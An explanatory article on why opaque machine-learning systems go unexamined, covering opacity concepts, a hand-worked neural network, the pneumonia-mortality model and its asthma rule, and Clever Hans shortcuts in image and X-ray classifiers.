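# The black-box problem in machine learning: why opaque systems go unexamined when their outputs seem useful

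## What makes a machine-learning system a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose inner workings that person does not know or understand. The makers of a machine-learning system can usually inspect every number in it but may still be unable to explain why it gave one answer and not another. Opacity is the property of being a black box to someone.

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that uses examples to find the rule leading from question to answer, instead of writing the rule themselves. Many of the resulting systems are deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, in which numbers learned from data determine the behaviour. They recognise objects in images, predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions in ordinary language. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*,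 surveys the philosophical work on these systems, beginning with the observation that they do very well at tasks that call for knowledge, yet even computer scientists struggle to say why they give the outputs they do. People rely on them anyway, sometimes rightly, and a good part of the black-box problem is telling when that reliance is justified.

### How a network gets from inputs to an output

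A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or the income and age of a loan applicant. The network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum before passing the result to the next layer. One common function, max(0, s), replaces a negative sum s with zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. The weights make up most of the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

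Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two units, h1 and h2, and one output:

h1 = max(0, 2x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + 3h2

For the input (1, 2), the first unit gives 2 − 2 = 0, the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the output is 0 + 3 = 3. For the input (2, 1), the first unit gives 4 − 1 = 3, the second gives 0 because its result, −1, is negative, and the output is 3 + 0 = 3. The two outputs came through different units, but someone who sees only the 3 can't tell which unit produced it.

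Even when two inputs give the same output, how the system reached it matters as soon as anything changes. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 3, but raising x2 by one changes the first output to 6 and the second to 2. If the output were a patient's risk and x2 the dose of a drug, a doctor who raised both patients' doses by one would double the first patient's risk and cut the second's by a third.

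Two networks can produce the same outputs but work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and gives its colour as output, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. For a picture of a skull, one network came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment that evolved pictures without a fixed target, and the other came from conventional training towards that exact image. Kumar and colleagues also drew the activity of every internal unit as a picture. The evolved network was fairly orderly, with separate parts for separate features, while the trained one had broken the same regularities into scattered and tangled pieces. Whether large models have the same disorder is still a hypothesis, and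 the evidence comes from a toy problem, but the skull result shows that a person could check every output a network will ever give and still not know how it produces them.

### How training sets the numbers

In practice, a training procedure chooses a network's weights, rather than a person as in the small example above. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. It starts with random weights, runs an example with a known answer through the network, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next example. When training ends, the developers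 test the network on examples they had set aside. If it does well, they usually put it to use. If not, they change some settings and train it again.

Suppose the right answer for (1, 2) is 4, so the network's 3 is too low by one. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, one training step moves the weight on h2 in the output from 3 to 3.02. Inside h2, the weight on x2 moves from 1 to 1.12 and the weight on x1 from −1 to −0.94. The first unit contributed nothing to the answer and, by the usual convention, its weights don't change. The second unit now gives 2.24 − 0.94 = 1.30, and the output is 3.02 × 1.30, or about 3.93. The output for (2, 1) is still 3.

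The arithmetic made x2 count for more without anyone deciding that it should. The weight on x2 moved six times as far as the weight on h2, because it multiplies an input of 2 and its effect then passes through a weight of 3. If that 3 had been a 5, the step would have been larger. Stein and Raidl call this process feedback. The state of the whole network determines how far each weight moves, and each move changes that state for the next step. A patient person can keep track of these changes when there are only six weights.

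### What changes with billions of parameters

Reading a billion parameters at one per second, day and night, would take a person almost 32 years and be of little use. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers normally have the parameter values and are often the first to call for further explanation. The effect of one value depends on many others, and networks often represent abstract features of the data in internal patterns that do not correspond to any single parameter. Interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, aims to find these patterns.

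Training data can also be hard to audit. Stein and Raidl describe a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang in which an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the resulting model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. An auditor could have looked through the entire training set without noticing anything wrong. Large language models, which are networks trained on text to produce text, have training sets too large for any auditor to read in full.

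This is why Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing the reasons for a finished model's predictions, or what patterns in the world it has picked up. Learning opacity is not understanding how training produced that model. Søgaard (2024) had already drawn a similar distinction in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. Stein and Raidl also explain why learning opacity persists even among people from whom nothing is hidden. A network's designers have the algorithm, the settings, the data and the code, which are in effect a perfect description of the process.

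Even a complete description of a system does not always let anyone predict its behavior. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a rule from population biology that takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Although the rule is fully known, the only practical way to learn where a starting value leads is to run it. Training is less erratic, but it also depends on where it starts. In one set of experiments that Stein and Raidl cite, two ways of drawing the random initial weights led to differences of up to 12% in test error. In another, a network trained successfully from one kind of start and failed to train at all from the other. Developers often choose such settings by guesswork and then adjust them by trial and error.

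Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since feedback and sensitivity to data are part of how these systems learn. They also suspect that there may be no way to reduce opacity other than building understandable models from the outset. This second claim is much less secure than the first, because their argument concerns a process that is hard to foresee while it runs. A finished model does not change, so a researcher can experiment on it for as long as funding allows.

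### Secrecy, skill and scale

Systems other than deep neural networks can also be black boxes, and complexity is only one reason why people cannot see how a system works. The standard division comes from Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems that filter spam, flag credit card fraud and score applicants for loans and insurance. Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the form of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

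Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither does much about a billion interacting parameters. Confusing them also makes secrecy too easy to excuse, since a company that keeps a short formula to itself may be glad if the public thinks the difficulty is mathematical. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, relay an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is proprietary and so a black box to anyone without access, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. Some hospital risk scores are also simple but secret.

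The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most widely quoted definition of opacity, writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning all the steps that matter for knowing or justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not come to know them. Humphreys counts most simulations as essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to retrace in practice.

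The definition is clear but very easy to satisfy. People hardly ever know all the relevant facts about anything, as *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) observes, and they cannot always say in advance which facts will be relevant. By this standard, aspirin is opaque to nearly everyone who takes it. *Deep opacity and AI* reasonably objects that writers on the subject have not sufficiently explained when opacity is a problem, and for whom. Under one revised definition, which it credits to Durán and Formanek, a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey the steps that would justify its result. This is closer to what a patient or a judge has reason to care about.

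### Opaque to whom, and for what

Humphreys's definition refers to a person and a time. Zednik takes this to mean that no system is opaque in itself, and gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller enters the applicant's details and needs to know what format to use and which output to pass on. A back-office employee uses that output to decide whether to grant the loan. The software engineers need to know what happens between input and output so that they can repair the program. A regulator's examiner needs to establish whether the program complies with privacy and discrimination laws. The example also includes the applicant and earlier borrowers, whose repayment records supplied the training data.

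A complete list of the program's weights might help the engineers, but it would tell a refused loan applicant nothing. The applicant wants to know which facts in the application, such as income or address, counted against it, and the weights don't describe the decision in those terms. What a person needs to know also depends on their purpose. An engineer can find out whether a new program predicts defaults better than the old one by comparing their results, but has to examine how the program works to learn why it keeps refusing nurses.

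*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) treats opacity as a barrier to knowledge that depends partly on who is trying to understand the system. It also has an objective side, in that a deep neural network is more opaque than a set of rules written by a person. These two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because one system can be harder to understand than another for practically everyone and still be harder for some people than for others.

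Zednik distinguishes two broad ways for developers to deal with complexity. They can avoid it by building an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read what each input contributes. An example is a score that gives two points for being over 65 and one point for a fever. Or they can build whatever works best and then apply an explanation method, a technique that estimates which inputs or internal parts produced a given output. Some explanation methods highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the result. Others change an input slightly and record how the output changes.

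Applying the method of slight changes to the little network at (1, 2) shows that increasing x2 raises the output, while applying it at (2, 1) shows that increasing x2 lowers it. Each result is correct for its own case, but a person who took either one as a description of the model would get the direction of x2's effect wrong in the other case.

### Success as a reason not to look

The obstacles described so far stop people who want to look inside a system, but often nobody wants to. The sociologist of science Bruno Latour called this blackboxing in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the process in which scientific and technical work is "made invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs well, people attend only to its inputs and outputs. Latour's example is an overhead projector that nobody at a lecture thinks about until it breaks down. Repairers then gather round it, and the audience remembers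 that it consists of a lens, a bulb and other parts, each with its own job.

Machine-learning systems differ from Latour's projector in two ways that make the black-box problem worse. The repairers know what a lens is for, but someone who opens up a neural network finds numbers such as 1.12 and −0.94, with no obvious purpose. A broken projector also goes dark, whereas a model that has gone wrong usually keeps producing outputs of the same form as before, such as a score between 0 and 1 or a well-made paragraph. In Latour's story, people look inside the projector because it breaks down. If a model's failures look just like its successes, people may never be prompted to look inside it.

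Still, leaving a black box unexamined can be reasonable. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, and where researchers have compared its predictions with data, a large share have turned out to be very accurate. Given that record, Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. Because the justification comes from the record, it would be no weaker if nobody ever found out how the model works.

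Doboszewski and Elder defend the same idea for the imaging of black holes, where nobody can travel to the object to compare it with the image. The data come from a few radio telescopes and are so sparse that very different images would fit them. Astronomers are considering using machine learning to work through the backlog. Doboszewski and Elder argue that an opaque method can be reliable here if other methods independently check its results, and that where such checks exist there is little need to insist on explanations. They worry instead about opacity in the physical simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Any machine-learning model trained on those simulations would reproduce their faults.

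A system's record of success is good evidence if it comes from cases like the next one and was checked by people who had another way of finding out the truth. But a record may consist only of an absence of complaints, and to users the two kinds of record feel much the same.

People in medicine and credit scoring often summarize a model's performance with a single figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model scores five patients. The two who are ill get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who are well get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an ill patient with a well one, and the ill patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking,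 halving all five scores would leave it unchanged. But the ill patient who scored 0.9 would now score 0.45, and a doctor who read the scores as probabilities would think that patient more likely well than ill. The AUC also doesn't show how the model arrived at its scores.

A good record also changes the behaviour of the people who work with a system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, or to stop looking for that evidence. For example, a driver may follow the navigation system past a "road closed" sign, or may stop reading road signs after a year of good directions. A driver who has stopped reading signs may go for years without an accident and will find it hard to see the problem.

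Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. An engineer who certifies a bridge is accountable because, if the bridge cracks, a licensing board can demand to see the calculations and take away the engineer's licence. If the engineer certified the bridge because a program rated it safe, the board can still take away the licence, but nobody can explain the decision. The engineer has no calculations to show, and the company that sold the program may reply that it only offered advice.

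In Zednik's bank example, the engineers can look inside the system, but the refused applicant is the one with a reason to. Access and motive are often split between different people in this way. So there are four things to find out about any opaque system that people have come to rely on: who could have looked inside, why they did or did not, what anyone found, and who answered for the result.

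## A pneumonia model that researchers declined to use

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was their most accurate model, and they had access to every weight in it, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what patterns it relied on.

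The project aimed to lower the cost of care by finding patients who could safely stay at home. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a model that doctors could consult when they were unsure whether to admit a patient. The project's clinicians wanted the death rate among patients it rated low-risk to be no more than about 1%. Ideally, the model would also need only a few findings about each patient and be simple enough to work out on paper, which a neural network was unlikely to be.

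### How much accuracy was at stake

The project had two sets of patient records, and the network's lead was much larger on one than on the other. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The network had about 600 weights, which is tiny by present standards. All eight kinds of model did well. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

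The second set covered 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it to predict a broader outcome: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for failing breathing or circulation. They compared the network with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. On 686 test patients, the network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

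The gap of 0.86 to 0.77 probably overstates how much predictive performance is lost by choosing a readable model. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients but did worse when trained on 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the method used to select its variables may have caused the drop. A model of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 on the same test patients, and the difference between its score and the network's was not statistically significant.

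The incentive to use the network was still strong. The 2005 paper estimated that following the network's advice would cut admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. It also estimated that no more patients would come to harm at home than already did.

### The asthma rule

One of the other models came from a program that produced if-then rules. A typical rule predicted low risk for a patient who was under 23 and had a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the program produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without one.

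Caruana's group took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), this care was so effective that patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

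To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, 11% of other patients die after ordinary care, and 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a lower risk for asthmatic patients. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who can go home, it will send away the patients who most need to stay, and their death rate will rise from 5% to 20%.

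Testing the model on patients left out of its training data would not reveal the problem. Those patients had received the same care as the ones it was trained on, so rating asthmatic patients as low-risk would improve the model's score.

The researchers had anticipated the general problem. Their large database contained only patients whom doctors had admitted to hospital, so they had to assume, as the 1997 paper states, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for asthma. The savings estimate in the 2005 paper relied on a similar assumption. Of the 394 test patients who would have been assigned to home treatment based on the network's predictions, 132 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how those patients would have fared at home.

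The asthma rule does not appear in the project's papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005, so the account of its discovery depends on what Caruana and colleagues wrote later. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because they found it again when they reanalysed the larger database in 2015.

### Why they did not simply repair the network

Because a weaker method had learned the asthma pattern from the same kind of data, the researchers inferred that the neural network had learned it too. Nobody ever found the pattern in the network itself. The inference is a good one, but they could have checked it by giving the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two predicted risks.

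Caruana and colleagues also list several ways the researchers could have fixed the network, including retraining it without asthmatic patients and removing asthma from its inputs. The researchers still declined to use it because it might have learned similar patterns that they had no reason to look for. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. A researcher can test the network for this pattern, but only after suspecting it.

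Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gave asthma a separate weight. The researchers could see that this weight was negative and could change it to zero or a positive number. They went ahead only with models they could interpret.

In this case, the people with access to the model would also have had to defend using it, and they were working with doctors. They were also lucky that someone had trained a rule-based model alongside the network. Otherwise, people might have seen only the network's good test results.

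### Reading the same records in 2015

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of additive model, a model that works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds the contributions together. They used 46 features, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had cancer. The formula is:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

On the left, y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number, positive or negative. The model can therefore add and subtract any amount without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

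On the right, β0 is the starting score, about −2.2 when one patient in ten dies. Each fj is a curve showing how many points feature j adds or subtracts at each of its values. For example, the age curve subtracts about 0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero around 70, and adds 0.35 at 86. In logistic regression, each of these curves must be a straight line.

Each fij does the same for a pair of features whose effects depend on each other. For example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The procedure fits the single-feature curves first and then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. A person can view each term as a graph or a coloured grid.

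If a patient is 86, which adds 0.35 to the score, and has a fever above 41.5°C, which adds about 1, and the other terms come to zero, the score is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85. That converts to a 30% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term lowers the score by 0.3 (a made-up figure), the risk falls to 24%. A doctor who knows why that term is negative can set it to zero, which returns the risk to 30%, or change it to +0.3, which raises the risk to 37%, without changing the other 55 terms.

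However, the new value is the doctor's judgement, and the data cannot confirm it. The records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients whom hospitals send home, and Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that it would be unethical to find out by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital. The advantage of the edit is that other doctors can see it and dispute it.

On the test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It also beat two less readable methods that combine many decision trees. According to Caruana's 2017 account, it was as accurate as the best networks from the original project.

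In the model, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each also appeared to lower the risk of death, which confirmed the fear that had stopped the researchers in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before anyone removes or edits those terms. The original researchers had not noticed either pattern. If they had corrected the network only for asthma and then used it, it might well have recommended sending these patients home.

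Another oddity was that the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored normal values as zero, the same as missing ones.

### Whether to require readable models

The pneumonia study is now often cited in debates about what people should demand of a model before relying on it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that using them often doesn't reduce accuracy. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret program for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

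Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate, because people who understand a result can find and correct mistakes in the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. The missing heart rates are the kind of problem people can find this way.

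Rudin's main policy proposal is to bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin co-wrote, would require anyone who wants to use a black box to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This standard is very demanding because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists.

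The philosopher Alex John London took the other side in 2019, arguing that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk. Medicine, London argues, has always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium steadies mood. Explanations have also done harm, as when surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from coming back, which clinical trials later showed to be false. London would instead insist on carefully testing each system for the particular task it will perform.

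London also thinks the asthma example proves less than people assume. The model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. Caruana largely agrees, noting that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the asthma pattern left in. They disagree about how to catch such a mistake in time.

The pneumonia case favours reading the model before testing it on patients. Reading the rule took the researchers one meeting. A proper trial, such as the one the 1997 paper proposed, in which only some doctors would have the model's advice, might also have exposed the problem. But asthmatic patients would have had to go home and get worse before the trial could reveal it, and because they were a minority, a good average result could have hidden the harm to them.

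Inspecting a model has limits too. Everyone at that meeting could see that the asthma rule was odd, but they would probably all have missed a slightly wrong curve for blood sodium. A model that looks sensible also may not help patients, and showing that it does requires a trial. Cooper and colleagues cite one in their 2005 paper, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions of mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

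A possible compromise is to keep the black box and add an explanation method. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues object, according to the trade publication HealthExec, that the explanation comes from a second, simpler function that approximates the black box, while the black box still makes the decisions. Rudin adds that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even approximations can improve doctors' understanding of a system and the combined accuracy of doctor and system. In the pneumonia project, a rough explanation that mentioned asthma would have been enough to alert the researchers, but one that left out chest pain might have falsely reassured them.

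*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments for and against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This distinction matters less if the doctor supposed to check the system has stopped looking at other evidence.

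### Tables and images

How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up depends heavily on the kind of data. Medical records usually come as tables, in which each column, such as age or temperature, already means something to a doctor. Caruana and colleagues also tried their additive model on a much larger table, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 features and nearly 200,000 training patients. These are the AUC figures from the three studies of hospital records:

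| Prediction | Logistic regression | Other readable model | Best black box in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.857 (additive) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Dire outcome of pneumonia | 0.774 | 0.851 (35 rules) | 0.863 (neural network) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.783 (additive) | 0.784 (boosted trees) |

All three comparisons support Rudin on tabular data, although the model in the last one is hard to call "readable" because it has more than 4,000 terms and nobody is going to study them all. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk and show the top few. This explains individual predictions well, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed among the thousands until it affected a patient.

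Interpretability is harder to achieve with images, because a curve showing the effect of each pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains here and that interpretability is much more difficult to define, but maintains that developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. In an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021), Theodoros Evgeniou of the business school INSEAD called black boxes "by far the best AI model in terms of accuracy in medical imaging". He saw less of a difference in accuracy on simpler data, though with exceptions. Image models can also pick up misleading patterns, such as marks left by the X-ray equipment, and doctors have no list of rules in which they might notice them.

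## Image classifiers that were right for the wrong reason

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, such as boats, cars and horses. For years researchers used it as a benchmark for comparing programs that recognise objects. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small source tag printed at the bottom, usually on the left. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found that one accurate classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses.

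This classifier was a Fisher vector model rather than a deep neural network. This older kind of program summarises the edges and textures in each part of a picture as a long list of numbers, then takes a weighted sum of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep network using average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. Across all 20 kinds of object, the deep network was clearly better, scoring 72 out of 100 against 60. On horses, however, it scored 81.60 and the Fisher vector model 80.45, so nobody would have suspected a problem from the horse scores.

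The researchers confirmed the problem by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. Similarly, it recognised boats by the water in the lower half of the picture. The boats often counted as evidence against the label "boat" because they blocked the water. The model classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

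Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that was famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. According to Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hans got about 90% of the answers right by reading the questioner's reactions. He failed when he could not see the questioner's face, much as the classifier failed without the tag.

Anyone could have downloaded the pictures and seen the tags, but nobody reported them for almost a decade. Samek and Müller assume that no one had checked the thousands of pictures systematically, and add that someone who did could easily have missed the tags. The labellers had been asked about horses, and the small printed tags were irrelevant to that task.

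### Tracing an output back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with an explanation method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's output and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among the units before that, until every pixel has a share. The basic rule is:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the share, or relevance, of unit j, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j's sum, calculated as unit i's value times the weight between them. Each unit's relevance therefore goes to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

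The small network from the earlier example has units h1 = max(0, 2x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and output h1 + 3h2. For the input (1, 2), the output of 3 comes entirely from h2, so h2 receives a relevance of 3. Inside h2, x2 contributes 2 and x1 contributes −1, for a sum of 1. So x2 receives 2/1 × 3 = 6 and x1 receives −1/1 × 3 = −3, which add up to 3. For the input (2, 1), h1 receives the relevance of 3 instead, and the same steps give 4 to x1 and −1 to x2.

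The method makes a heatmap of a picture by colouring each pixel according to its relevance. For horse pictures, the deep network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were brightest on the corner with the tag.

### Sorting the heatmaps into groups

A person can study a few heatmaps but not thousands, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a program to sort them. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid of numbers and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. It then looks for groups of heatmaps that are linked mostly to one another.

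Suppose there are four heatmaps, A to D, linked only as A–B and C–D. The program puts these links into a matrix, with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two heatmaps are linked. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros is the number of separate groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins B to C, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group to see what they have in common.

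The program found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. The heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The other two groups both centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

The sorting also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. This network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. For a picture of an aeroplane in flight, this usually added plain blue strips at the top and bottom, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing the shortcut.

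They then tested the finding by altering the pictures. Filling the strips with random noise sharply lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and adding sky-blue strips to pictures without aeroplanes tended to raise it. This shortcut mattered less than the horse tag, because the network relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves. Still, Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that such a model might report many aeroplanes that aren't there if connected to a camera pointed at the sky.

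### Why the test pictures did not reveal the tag

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the model was meant to detect. Testing on held-out examples catches a model that has memorised its training data, but not one that relies on a shortcut. If 20 of 100 horse pictures have a tag and a developer splits them at random into two halves, about 10 tagged pictures will be in each half. A model that learns to identify horses by the tag in the first half can use it to classify tagged pictures correctly in the second. Adding more test pictures from the same source would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

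*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes shortcuts that reflect the world from those created by how people collected the data. Boats are usually on water, whereas the link between horses and copyright notices came from the choice of pictures. The survey also explains why models learn shortcuts even when better evidence is available. Training gives the model only pictures and labels, which don't specify that "horse" refers to the animal rather than the copyright notice. Training tends to favour the shortcut if it is easier to learn or less variable than the animal.

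### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In medicine, a shortcut can make a model seem ready for patients when it isn't. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained deep networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing. The three sets contained 158,323 X-rays in total.

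A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each of its own sources separately, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and only 20% of those without. A model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

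The images contained ample information about where they came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

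This shows that a network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
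| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well on images from its own sources and from Indiana. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network scored on its own sources, but its results in Indiana were worse for all four sets in which pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. A developer with no outside data would have picked the first network in the table, which did worst in Indiana.

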